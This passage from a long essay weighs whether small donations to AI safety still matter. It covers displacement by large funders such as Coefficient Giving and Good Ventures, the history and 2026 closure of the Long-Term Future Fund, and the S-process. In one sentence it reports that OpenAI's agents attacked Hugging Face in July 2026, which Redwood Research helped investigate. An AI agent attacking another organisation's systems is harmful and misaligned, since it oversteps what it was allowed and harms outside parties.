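| 20% | 82% | 88% | 94% |
| 50% | 55% | 70% | 85% |
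| 80% | 28% | 52% | 76% |
| 100% | 10% | 40% | 70% |

These figures overstate the gift's value in one way, because they are calculated as if projects the large funder would refuse were as good as those it would fund. Funders usually have reasons for refusing. If the refused projects are half as good, the 0.2 in the calculation becomes 0.1, and the 76% and 28% fall to 66% and 18%.

A gift that keeps only 18% of its value still does more good than money in a savings account, which does none. Displacement also affects bed nets, since large funders pay for those too. A donor who estimates that $10,000 saves 7.6 lives through AI safety and two through bed nets can't reduce the first figure to 28% of its value and leave the second unchanged. If both gifts lose the same share of their value, AI safety still saves almost four times as many lives.

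The disagreement is therefore mostly about k. A critic of Todd's argument described three ways a large funder might behave. If it has a fixed annual budget, it spends the freed money on its next-best project. If it funds everything above a fixed bar, it has already funded every project that is good enough, so the freed money stays in the bank. If it funds every good project it has time to assess, the money also stays in the bank. The critic found the last case the most plausible because, by Todd's own estimate, donors were spending only about 1% of their available capital a year.

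Todd replied that funders lower their bar as money accumulates, even if this takes years. In his example, which uses invented numbers, donors have $10 billion. The first $1 billion spent does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100, and the $100 billion after that does 10. The donors' money does 190 units per dollar on average, but their last dollar does 100. If small donors add $1 million, it also does 100 units per dollar, regardless of who pays for which project. A second fortune of $10 billion would average only 19, because most of it would have to go to 10-unit projects. So a new billionaire can make everyone's next dollar much less valuable, while a small donor barely affects it.

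Global health offers some evidence that funders lower their bar when they have more money. In November 2025, GiveWell was funding programmes at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark. Coefficient gave it $1 billion in July 2026, and both organisations lowered their thresholds. The money paid for more programmes of slightly lower value.

The critic still has a point about existential risk research, because Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers can leave money unspent. Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, intended in 2021 to give everything away within a few decades, so that money is delayed rather than lost. But a delay can be as bad as a loss. If an AI catastrophe is likely to come within ten years or not at all, a dollar that Coefficient spends in fifteen years can't help prevent it. One commenter made a similar objection to Todd, who had defended Open Philanthropy's low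 spending by saying that it expected to find much better projects later.

Coefficient's rapid growth in 2026 makes a long delay less likely than it was in 2021. The 10% figure now looks too pessimistic for AI safety, but nobody outside Coefficient has the data to calculate a better one.

### Grants that come in lumps

A donor might also worry that $5,000 is too little to pay for anything. Suppose a fund makes grants of $50,000 each and has more good applications than money. After making as many grants as it can, it has less than $50,000 left. A gift of $5,000 enables another grant only if at least $45,000 was left, which happens about one time in ten.

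1/10 × $50,000 = $5,000

If a grant is $50,000, a $5,000 gift has a one in ten chance of enabling an extra grant in that round, so in expectation it pays for $5,000 of work. In the trial round that ran out of money, grants averaged about $30,000, so the chance would have been roughly one in six. Any money left over after a round can also go towards the next one.

Lumpy costs, such as a researcher's salary, are a bigger problem when a donor gives directly to a charity that can't use part of the amount. A commenter on Todd's argument pointed out that a research organisation may already have hired everyone it considers worth hiring, so its next hire might be much worse than its last. It also can't spend 1% more by hiring 1% of a good researcher. Todd answered that the value of extra money declines smoothly across the whole community, even if it drops sharply at one organisation. This should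 reassure donors to a fund with many applicants. A donor to a single group should find out what it would do with slightly more money and whether it can raise the rest of what it needs.

### Areas that Good Ventures left

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would stop expanding into new causes. It said the decision was not a judgment on the grantees' work. It also said it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

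This is a good situation for a small donor, because a gift doesn't displace the large funder's money and the funder's refusal isn't much evidence that the work is bad. Before 2024, Good Ventures accepted almost everything that Open Philanthropy recommended. A commenter on a post in Luke Muehlhauser's *lukeprog's quick takes* noted that people could once assume that most of Open Philanthropy's staff had doubts about a project it didn't fund. Since the change, the staff may like a project that Good Ventures won't pay for.

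Moskovitz explained his reasons in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, a post in which Berger discussed the decision for Open Philanthropy. He said that time, energy, stress and political influence all limited him more than money did, and that the many commenters who thought he was worried about his public image were taking too narrow a view. He also didn't want to pay for work he didn't believe in, and he would be blamed for grants even if he let others decide on them. For example, people in San Francisco had attacked him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because a 2019 grant had gone to a group that later backed Boudin. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin.

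But small donors had trouble using the opportunity because nobody published a full list of the abandoned areas. Berger's post mentioned only research on digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Commenters added wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Most of these have little to do with existential risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that his organisation could no longer get grants either, although he considered its work important for AI safety.

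Other money has filled some of the gap. Longview has a private fund for research on digital minds, open to people who give more than $100,000. Good Ventures was again willing to support work on digital minds, and would consider more right-of-center AI policy and research on humanity's long-term strategy, according to a 1 October 2025 addition to *An update from Good Ventures*. A donor who used the 2024 list today could easily pay for work that Good Ventures would fund.

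### Gifts that a billionaire can't make well

The law prevents large funders from making some gifts. Todd noted in 2021 that many political campaigns couldn't accept more than $5,000 from one donor, so 200 people of more modest means can together give such a campaign $1 million, which a billionaire can't do alone. In *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?* (2024), Jeff Kaufman, whose own research had Open Philanthropy's support, adds that money given directly to American candidates goes further than money given to outside groups, which can accept unlimited sums. Foreign politics is even harder for a large American funder, since some grants would be illegal and others would discredit the recipients.

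A campaign for AI regulation with 2,000 small donors can show politicians that voters care, while the same campaign funded by a billionaire may look like the billionaire's project. This advantage applies much more to advocacy than to research, because a laboratory's results are equally true whoever funds it.

Large funders also avoid some work because it might embarrass them. A mild example is funding charities that raise money for other charities. According to one reply to the discouraged donor, large philanthropists find it slightly undignified to pay for fundraising, so Coefficient does it only when each dollar brings in many more. A private donor has no such reputation to protect, but she has to judge whether the fundraisers are counting money that people would have given anyway.

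A project that could embarrass its funder may also harm the whole field, and a donor doesn't prevent that harm by being unknown. The danger grows with the number of independent donors. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of 20 donors has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it is a good idea. If any one of them can pay for it, the chance that it gets the money is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

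Just as one careless AI company among ten can cause harm even if the other nine are careful, one donor can fund a harmful project that the others turned down. A donor who knows that others have considered a project and refused to fund it should find out why before assuming that they were just timid.

Funders may also reject fewer projects for being strange than people suppose. A grantmaker at EA Funds said in 2021 that its funds hadn't been rejecting longtermist proposals for this reason, and found it easy to pass them to private donors when necessary. EA Funds wanted donors who gave more than $500,000 a year for this, and advised everyone else to give to the funds.

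### Small projects and people one knows

Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move $30 million a year, or about $15,000 an hour over 2,000 working hours. If assessing a $5,000 project takes three hours, the grantmaker could have moved $45,000 to something else in that time. A busy grantmaker may therefore be right to ignore an excellent small project, and a donor who moves less money per hour may be right to fund it. The 58 endorsed projects that missed out on funding in the trial round suggest that such projects exist.

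But the donor's time also has value. Someone who values her time at $30 an hour and spends 40 hours deciding where to give $2,000 has used $1,200 worth of time. If fifty donors each spend ten hours researching the same charity before giving $1,000, they spend 500 hours, mostly repeating each other's work, to give $50,000. Todd recommended a day or two of research a month, but only to people who might give between $100,000 and $2 million a year.

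Kaufman's experience is discouraging because he is the kind of donor who might do well choosing projects himself. He understands the field, gives a significant part of his income and knows the advantages of giving independently. In *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?*, he admits that his family had mostly given to funds and hadn't made much use of those advantages, because comparing projects is a lot of work and he and his wife both have demanding jobs. A donor lottery, in which the winner decides where everyone's money goes, wouldn't have helped, since they wouldn't have wanted to take time off to compare projects if they won. He knew of no adviser for people giving between $20,000 and $100,000 a year.

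Donors can research a gift more quickly when they already know the people involved. Todd suggested giving a capable friend enough money to change careers, attend graduate school or try out a new organisation. A large funder would have to work out from an application form what the donor has learned about the friend over several years.

People who work in the field have the most knowledge of this kind. They hear about projects that funders don't hear about in time, and can compare them better than most donors can. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team, writing in a personal capacity in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, rejected the belief that small gifts merely displace large ones, and mentioned that several senior colleagues had argued the point. Another staff member there was saving for a five-figure gift, having often seen very good work that the organisation couldn't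 fund or couldn't fund quickly enough. A donor's speed probably matters less now that Coefficient decides faster.

Knowing someone well can also make a donor a worse judge. One of Todd's readers described a friend who made good money lending to acquaintances, because he knew better than any bank who would repay him. Then one defaulted, and he found it hard to demand the money from a friend. Stopping a grant to a friend whose research is going nowhere may be just as hard. Kaufman thinks that, on balance, having so many friends and colleagues become possible funders of one another does social harm.

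The risk is greatest when professional grantmakers have already refused the friend. Another donor described supporting people whom grantmakers had passed over because of a bad meeting, or because none of the grantmakers knew them. Such a gift sometimes corrects an unfair decision, but the grantmakers may have heard about missed deadlines or mistreated staff from people who would never tell the applicant's friends.

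### Dependence on one funder

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, once said that Open Philanthropy was nervous about paying for more than half of an organisation's budget, because a grantee with nobody else to turn to worries about annoying its funder. He called this an unhealthy relationship, but said Open Philanthropy was sometimes paying 95% of a grantee's budget.

The 2024 withdrawals showed that the worry was justified. Grantees lost their main source of money even though the funder had no complaint about their work. Berger called so much reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes. Habryka, who had worked on two grant programmes meant to attract other donors, held Open Philanthropy largely responsible. He wrote that it had declined to support the programmes and had discouraged him from continuing. Moskovitz accepted much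 of the blame and said that he wanted more funders too.

This dependence extends to organisations the public may rely on. When OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research. Smith reported that Coefficient helped to start Redwood and still funds it. Redwood doesn't need OpenAI's money to survive, which is good for an investigator, but it would be in trouble if Coefficient's priorities changed.

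A single small gift barely reduces a group's dependence on one large funder. If a group has a budget of $2 million and gets 90% of it from one funder, another $1,000 from someone else lowers that share to 89.96%. The group would need 200 such gifts to run for five weeks on small donations alone. Todd added that small donors diversify an organisation's support only if they decide independently of the large funder. Copying Coefficient's grants is easy but gives up this benefit, because a donor who funds an organisation because Coefficient does will probably stop when Coefficient stops.

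### Coefficient's own case for more funders

In its October 2025 appeal to rich donors, Coefficient Giving claimed that it could typically recommend projects two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main client. One reason was that Good Ventures declined some projects that Coefficient's staff thought outstanding. Another was that policy groups need funders who suit their politics and their country, such as conservative donors for a conservative group or European donors for a group working on European policy. Coefficient also admitted that it had blind spots that independent funders could correct.

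The claim is plausible, but it comes from an organisation looking for clients, and the appeal gave no calculation to support it. The appeal's example of work that might not suit Good Ventures was AI policy work by conservative groups, but Good Ventures had become open to more of that work the day before. The advice is also available only to people who give at least $250,000 a year, so someone with $1,000 can't ask for the list of projects that are supposed to be two to five times as good.

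Coefficient also argues that a gift can attract money instead of displacing it. Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from Good Ventures, so each dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about one more. Suppose a group wants $1 million and will take no more than half from Good Ventures. If others have given $300,000, Good Ventures can give $300,000, and another $1,000 from a small donor raises the total by $2,000. Once others have given $500,000, Good Ventures can cover the rest of the budget, and further gifts displace its money.

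If Good Ventures matches a $1,000 gift, the match doesn't double the gift's value, because Good Ventures would have used its $1,000 for something else. If that would have done 70% as much good, the match adds only 30%, and the gift is worth 1.3 times its face value. If the money would have sat almost idle and done only 10% as much good, the gift is worth 1.9 times its face value. Matching is therefore worth more when the funder's money would otherwise sit idle, which is also when a gift loses the most value by displacing that money. Karnofsky thought small donors got some multiplier, but less than one to one. If an employer matches a gift with money it would otherwise have kept, the donor does get about twice as much for her gift.

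In December 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) published donation suggestions from its staff, who chose many of them because they suited individual donors. The list was not meant to show Coefficient's strongest grantees. Four days later, Coefficient Giving (2025) described where some of its staff were donating their own money. These staff probably understand displacement better than anyone, so their giving is evidence that small gifts matter. The evidence is modest because people also donate out of habit or conviction, and staff who had decided not to give wouldn't have been included.

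### Giving, changing career or volunteering

Using made-up numbers, Todd put donating to the movement's main causes at around the 98th percentile of the things a person might do, and ambitious work on the problems themselves between the 99.5th and 99.9th. He never claimed giving was the best thing most of his readers could do. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income and so has an interest in the answer, argued in 2022 that giving might have lost value compared with some careers, but not because the field had all the money it needed.

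For someone on an ordinary income, whether donating achieves much compared with becoming a safety researcher depends on who would otherwise get the research job. Suppose she earns $60,000 a year and gives away a tenth. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, her $6,000 pays for 3% of one, or about 11 days of the year. If she becomes a researcher instead, and the next-best candidate would have done the job 95% as well, she adds 5% of a researcher, slightly more than her donations did. If the job would have stayed empty, she adds a whole researcher, 33 times as much as her donations, before subtracting the good that her research salary could have done elsewhere.

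If EA Funds is right about the shortage of organisations, a newcomer applying for a junior research job may be easy to replace. Someone able to start and run an organisation may be hard to replace, since founders are scarce enough that Coefficient advertises for them. Most people on ordinary incomes can't easily take a research job or start an organisation, so their alternative to donating is spending the money on something like a holiday or a better car, rather than pursuing a career in AI safety.

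Volunteering usually does less good than donating. Someone who earns $30 an hour would make $6,000 before tax by working an extra four hours a week for 50 weeks. If she volunteered for those hours instead, and the charity could hire someone to do the same work for $20 an hour, she would save it $4,000, minus the cost of supervising her. She would do more good by working the extra hours and donating the pay, if her employer offers the hours and tax doesn't take too much. An accountant or programmer whose help would cost the charity $100 an hour would save it $20,000, and would do more good by volunteering.

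The discouraged donor's meetups may be a better use of an evening than any of this. They led to more donations and to more people working at organisations in the movement, but as with the training programmes, nobody knows how many of those people would have done the same without them.

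## The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

From 2017, donors who didn't have time to compare existential risk projects could give to the Long-Term Future Fund and let its managers compare them. EA Funds ran it, at first as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement. By the time it closed in August 2026, the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each.

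The first manager, Nick Beckstead, also made grants at Open Philanthropy. He explained in *EA Funds*, an update from CEA, that he had expected to use the fund for grants he wanted to make but couldn't through Open Philanthropy. He found fewer than expected and stepped down. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reports that his grants went mostly to established organisations and came with little explanation. The team that replaced him in 2018, which included Oliver Habryka, made more speculative grants and explained them at length. Some readers fiercely criticised its early choices in the comments.

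### From application to payment

The new team made grants in rounds. In early 2019 it took applications for a month, then reopened them for two more weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The managers voted independently, discussed the results and sent recommendations to CEA, which made its own checks before paying, as *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019) describes. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the round gave $875,150 to 21 grantees. The unexpected donation equaled more than four fifths of that total, so a single donor had a large effect on how many applicants got money.

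Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, let people apply at any time instead of in rounds. The fund grew from 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020 to 263 grants worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. Applications rose from 211 to 878 between those periods, and the share funded rose from 16% to 30%.

By then the procedure was simpler. The chair assigned each application to one manager, who weighed its benefits, possible harms and cost and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score it, and the fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold. For most applications, only one manager looked closely, though Bergal usually acted as a second reader.

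The average score an application needed to win a grant depended on the fund's bank balance, because the fund generally spent what it received within months and didn't save for later years. This bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by August 2023. An application with scores of 3, 3 and 2 averages 2.67, so it would have won a grant in June 2023 and failed in August. The managers described a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a leading university who wants six months' pay for a project that excites their mentor but not the fund's managers. Most such applications just met the bar of 2.0 and fell slightly short of 2.5.

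Scores also depended on which managers gave them. In 2020 the fund looked for managers with strong backgrounds in AI safety because it expected more good applications in that area. *Long-Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020) introduced Bergal and Adam Gleave, who both worked on AI. By 2023 some managers and advisers thought the fund shouldn't make any biosecurity grants if it had only $100,000 to spend. The fund's official purpose stayed broadly longtermist, but in its last few years most of its work was on AI.

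### What another dollar would have bought

In August 2023 the fund's managers tried to show donors what the next donation would buy, whereas charities usually show their best past work. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked the applications from the previous six months by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and another manager, Linch, picked random examples from each budget level, and Linch altered and blended them into fictional grants.

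The table shows some of them. Each row lists projects that the fund probably couldn't have afforded on the budget above it.

| Raised over six months | What the fund might add | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year's pay for a highly recommended computer scientist to study new ways in which AI models fail | $55,000 |
| $1 million | A year's pay for a researcher with a new approach to understanding what happens inside AI models | $120,000 |
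| $5 million | A Spanish translation of a series of blog posts about AI and the future | $15,000 |
| $7.5 million | A year's pay for someone to try a different kind of AI research, after an earlier training grant produced little | $85,000 |
| $10 million | Travel for a student to present a paper that the managers didn't think was very important | $2,000 |

The bar of 2.9 fell between the second and third rows. Someone who donated in August 2023 was therefore funding projects like the Spanish translation, even if she gave because the computer scientist impressed her. The translation cost as much as saving three lives with bed nets. It could still be the better use of the money if it brought even one good researcher into the field, but that is a much less comfortable bet than the one in the first row.

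The list also showed that the fund's problem had changed from too few good applications to too little money. The bottom two rows needed more money than the fund had ever spent in six months before November 2022. Until then, even at the low bar of 2.0, it hadn't received enough good applications to spend $7.5 million in six months. Then FTX collapsed, donations fell, and the number and quality of applications went up.

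The managers published two more lists. One, in November 2023, described some of the most promising applications they had recently turned down, including $25,000 for research on a language model that plays chess. The 2024 list mixed fictional versions of grants the fund had narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected. It included:

- $6,000 for an engineer to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs;
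- $25,000 for a lawyer to finish a book on governing AI;
- $50,000 for a year of building an AI safety community in Southeast Asia;
- $105,000 for ten months' work on standards for companies that make DNA to order;
- $175,000 for three years of a PhD on making AI systems more predictable.

These lists are more useful than a page of success stories because a donor can decide whether she would fund the items near the funding threshold. The managers told donors to give elsewhere if they thought they could do better there, which is unusual in a fundraising appeal.

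But she can't tell from the lists how much good the items do. The descriptions left out most of what the managers knew about each applicant, and the applicant's quality strongly affected their decisions. The scores don't show this either, because managers mostly tried to work out which side of the bar an application fell on, so a score of 4 didn't mean they expected twice as much good as from a 2. A reader also pointed out that every grant in a group had the same chance of selection, whatever its size. The fund's grants ran from about $2,000 at the fifth percentile to $169,000 at the 95th, so a typical dollar went to a larger project than the typical example.

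In 2024 Linch also argued that the fund needed well over $1 million a year to do its job. A million dollars paid for about ten people for a year. He divided them between newcomers moving into the field and independent researchers outside the AI companies. He acknowledged that the same money would buy 200,000 to 250,000 bed nets. If saving a life costs $5,000, each of the ten people would have to do as much good in a year as saving 20 lives to match the nets. Someone working on a danger to eight billion people could conceivably do that much good, but nothing in the fund's lists shows that these people do.

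### Open Philanthropy's matching offer

The Long-Term Future Fund was closely tied to Open Philanthropy for years, though it looked like an alternative to it. Open Philanthropy had provided about 40% of the fund's money and, by 2023, the whole operating budget of EA Funds. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the fund. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, also sat on the board of EA Funds' parent organisation and regularly advised Parikh. Donors who gave to the fund to make the field less dependent on one funder may have thought it was more independent than it was.

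After FTX collapsed, the fund and Open Philanthropy both wanted more distance from each other, and *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) set out the plan. Bergal would step down as chair, and Parikh would report to a board member who didn't work at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 that others donated over the next six months, up to $3.5 million, instead of making a fixed grant. It wouldn't match donations from the largest donors, such as anyone who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the field, because Zabel didn't want the fund to come to depend on another major donor.

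A two-for-one match sounds as if it triples a gift, but like a one-for-one match from Good Ventures, it used money that could have done good elsewhere. If Open Philanthropy's $2 would otherwise have done 70% as much good, a $1 gift was worth

1 + 2 × (1 − 0.7) = $1.60

Zabel said that Open Philanthropy would probably have used the money for other longtermist grants, so the true value was likely closer to $1 than to $3. She also warned donors not to treat the match as a strong endorsement of the fund. One commenter suspected the match was a farewell grant, the kind a foundation makes when it has decided to leave an area.

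Parikh estimated that the fund could spend $1 million a month on projects above its funding bar. He expected donors to give $120,000 a month, which the match would raise to $360,000, leaving $640,000 of those projects unfunded. With the match, another $213,000 a month from donors would have closed the gap.

At the end of August, Parikh and Linch appealed for donations. Two weeks later, Linch and calebp (2023) reported in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. (Parikh posts as calebp, and EAIF is a sister fund that supports effective altruism itself.) Linch no longer considered the fund very short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good grants with more. A donor who read the original appeal in October and missed the update would have misjudged what her gift would do.

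Donors had used up the whole match by 21 December, which means they gave at least $1.75 million. By then the sister fund had used only $1.3 million of the $3.5 million it was offered, so donors weren't simply giving wherever they saw a match.

The separation was never complete. According to its *EA Funds operating expenses 2025* (2025), Open Philanthropy was still providing $602,000 for operating costs, mainly the salaries of people who handle grant logistics. This support let the fund promise donors that every dollar they gave would go to grantees, but the fund would have had trouble paying anyone if Open Philanthropy had stopped.

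### What the grants achieved

The best public evidence on the fund's results is Sempere's review of the grants it made in November 2018 and April 2019. He had no connection to the decisions and left out five grants where he saw a conflict of interest. For each of the other 23, he searched Google and two online forums for what the grantee had produced in the two or more years since, then judged whether the project had gone as well as one could have expected. He contacted few people because he wanted to get most of the value of a full evaluation with a fraction of the work.

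| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, but the top two rows contain 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. If every grant in the last row went well, the success rate would be 74% of grants. Some of those grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find, so finding nothing online didn't always mean that a grant had failed.

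Sempere published only two of his assessments in detail, because he worried that public criticism would hurt people who had taken reasonable risks. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI safety. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 in the two years after it. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents per view and thought even 30 cents would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected, but he didn't know how many viewers had become researchers or donors.

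The other was a $50,000 grant to a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in effective altruism and clear thinking. The organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept it going until 2020, when it started covering its own costs, and that it later ran 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere rated this as successful as expected. He also admitted that the case that it had done much good was about the same as three years earlier.

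The review mostly measured whether people did what they had promised. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether the grants did more good than buying bed nets would have, or compare grantees with rejected applicants. The review also covers less than 3% of the grants the fund eventually made. Sempere found that people with experience of doing what they proposed did much better than others, but this is hard to act on, because a fund that followed it strictly would back only people who could afford to start without pay.

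A success rate of 40% or 50% might be fine for a fund that makes risky grants. Ten grants of $40,000 can be worth making if nine achieve nothing and one helps to start an organisation as important as Timaeus. But to claim this defence, a fund has to find out how good its best grants were. Bergal picked out several, including the prediction site Manifold Markets, a tournament that studied forecasts of existential risk, and MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The choice was an insider's, and other funders also supported some of these projects. (MATS has since supplied the fund with many of its applicants. By 2024, more than two thirds of the trainees in a typical group were applying for grants.)

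Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any large donor had already done a review like his. No comparable public review seems to cover the hundreds of grants that came later. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the organisation assessed the fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations. Giving What We Can judged the fund a good place to give, but it looks at how grantmakers work and doesn't follow up individual charities.

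### Slow replies, few reports and many friends

From January 2022 to April 2023, half of applicants waited more than 29 days for an answer, which can be too long for someone deciding whether to turn down a job. The average wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days, much higher than the median because a few people waited a very long time.

Bergal described the causes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, written when she stepped down. The managers had other jobs and gave the fund 3 to 10 hours a week. Because applications arrived continuously, they had to track hundreds of separate deadlines. FTX's collapse brought more applications and made each decision harder. New managers also needed a lot of her help, and many left soon after they had learned the work. She accepted a fair share of the blame and apologised to applicants. She considered going back to rounds or turning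 the managers into independent regrantors, but decided she was unlikely to push for either before she left.

The effect on applicants could be serious. One wrote in 2023 that their experience with EA Funds was a significant part of their decision to shut down the organisation AI Safety Support. The applicant didn't give details, and Parikh apologised and asked for them.

Donors also learned less about grants as the fund grew. In August 2019, the manager most in favour of a grant usually wrote the public explanation, according to EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019). Three months later, Habryka wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund* that the managers had time for only short explanations. Bergal later stopped requiring detailed reports and let some grantees stay private. A public database listed the other grants, usually without the reasoning behind them.

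Bergal defended this as a tradeoff, since writing reports took time away from applications and some good applicants wouldn't have applied if the fund had published their names. The argument makes sense for any single grant, but over several years the practice left donors trusting the managers' judgment with little means of checking it, apart from lists of fictional grants.

The managers' friendships made this worse. One former manager didn't return after a break, partly because they had become sceptical, especially after FTX, of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. They wanted the fund to hire more full-time staff from a wider pool, even if the new people knew less about the field.

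Bergal had her own doubts about hiring experts. The fund wanted managers who did excellent research or ran organisations, but she wasn't convinced that such people should spend their time reading applications. The fund's basic difficulty was that it offered donors the judgment of people who usually had more valuable work to do.

### Why the fund closed

In 2024 Linch wrote that people had seriously discussed closing the fund as early as January 2022, and that most of the projects meant to replace it had never appeared. He was sceptical that anyone would take over all of its work soon. On 11 August 2026, Parikh announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the managers were stepping back and the fund was closing.

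He said other funders were now making many of the grants that had once come almost entirely from the fund. He and the other managers also had better uses for their time, including Lightcone Commons, the joint funding platform Habryka had just started. Another reason he gave was that the fund had relied on part-time managers, while CEA, which EA Funds had rejoined in 2025, needed people who could work through small applications full-time.

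The grants that most excited Parikh also tended to cause CEA the most legal trouble. They went to individuals or companies, or to projects close to politics, and some could have embarrassed CEA. Over time he noticed that he was adjusting which grants he would consider to suit CEA's needs. He thought CEA was making a reasonable choice but didn't want to work that way. The fund had attracted donors partly by promising to support strange projects that others avoided, so this adjustment was a loss that donors couldn't have seen from a list of its grants.

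Parikh decided not to hand the fund to new staff under the same name because he thought its record belonged to the people who had chosen the grants. That was fair to donors, who might otherwise have trusted the new staff because of their predecessors' results.

The fund still had about $3.7 million. The managers kept control of three quarters of it for existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund. Parikh argued that donors had trusted the managers personally, so the managers should decide where the money went. That is a good reason for the managers to keep the larger share, but a weaker one for giving the rest to new staff to spend. He answered that a fund starting with no money couldn't make grants to be judged on, and that the field needed a well-known place where strangers could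 apply at any time.

A conflict of interest remained, because Habryka was a manager of the closing fund and the founder of the platform that would receive much of its money. Lightcone agreed to waive its usual 5% fee, which would have come to about $100,000 on the roughly $2 million that the fund put in. A commenter welcomed this but said that bias in choosing grants mattered more than fees, since many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was unavoidable in such a small field, and acceptable if everyone recognised it. To recognise it, donors should at least know which grants went to the managers' friends.

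### The Transformative AI Fund

Like the old fund, the new one lets individuals and new organisations apply at any time without an introduction and typically makes grants of between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The seed money would pay for six grants of $150,000 or 90 of $10,000.

It drops general longtermist work, including biosecurity and nuclear projects that don't involve AI. Most of its grants should go to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and a minority to other subjects, such as digital minds. EA Funds tells people who doubt that AI will be especially transformative or dangerous to give elsewhere.

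The biggest change is in who chooses the grants. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis, runs the fund full-time and is hiring another grantmaker, while Parikh advises. Full-time staff should be able to answer applicants faster, though the fund hasn't yet promised a response time. It is less clear whether they will choose better grants. They will see more applications than part-time managers could, but Parikh doubts that full-time grantmaking develops good judgment.

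Lundin's team has promised to publish regular figures on its grants, with explanations of representative grants, and has asked donors to judge it by those reports. The first report is due before the end of 2026 and hadn't appeared by 1 November. If the reports include grants that failed, they will be more useful than anything the old fund regularly published in its later years.

Giving What We Can took the old managers' decision to hand over about $1 million as a good sign, but it is a weak one because Parikh was helping to set up the new fund and both funds belonged to the same organisation. Giving What We Can hasn't carried its earlier recommendation over to the new fund, which it plans to evaluate in early 2027, when there should be some grants to review.

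The closure has also delayed money from donors who never chose the Long-Term Future Fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that the organization's fund for catastrophic risks had passed donations to two others, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's public fund, both of which were closing. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements for evaluation in 2026, and only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready. Gifts that arrived before October will still go to the two closing funds for their final grants. Some of the money donated after that will wait until at least spring 2027, while Giving What We Can looks for grantmakers it can trust.

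## Other ways to give

Lightcone Commons, which receives the last of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, is meant for people who give away at least $100,000 a year, so most of the fund's donors can't use it. Someone with $1,000 needs another way to give, though she can use some of what the large donors learn.

### How the S-process works

Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both use the S-process, which lets several funders share several advisers. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The S stands for "simulation", because the software lets funders see where their money would go before anyone pays.

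1. Evaluators read the applications and state how much good successive dollars would do at each project. The first $50,000 might pay for an essential researcher and the next $50,000 for a less useful assistant.
2. They read each other's notes, argue, and revise their numbers.
3. Funders rate the evaluators in the same way. A funder might want one evaluator to direct her first $1 million and someone else to direct the rest.
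4. An algorithm passes each funder's money to the evaluator she values most at that point, and from there to the project that evaluator values most, until the money runs out.
5. Funders look at the result, make any final changes and pay.

In an invented example, Ana has $40,000 to give and Ben has $20,000. Two evaluators, Priya and Tom, have scored the first, second and third $10,000 that each project might receive.

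| Project | Priya's scores | Tom's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen sensor | 10, 8, 3 | 7, 2, 0 |
| Test of AI honesty | 6, 5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Nuclear winter study | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 4 |

Ana trusts Priya more, but thinks that once Priya has directed $30,000, her next choices would be worse than Tom's first ones. Ana therefore gives Priya $30,000 to direct and Tom $10,000. Ben trusts only Tom. Each evaluator now directs $30,000.

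Both evaluators want to fund the first $10,000 of the sensor's cost. On Lightcone Commons, people who want to fund the same thing split its cost in proportion to their budgets, so here each pays $5,000. Priya pays the second $10,000 alone, since Tom has better uses for his money. Each then continues down their own list.

| Project | From Priya's budget | From Tom's budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
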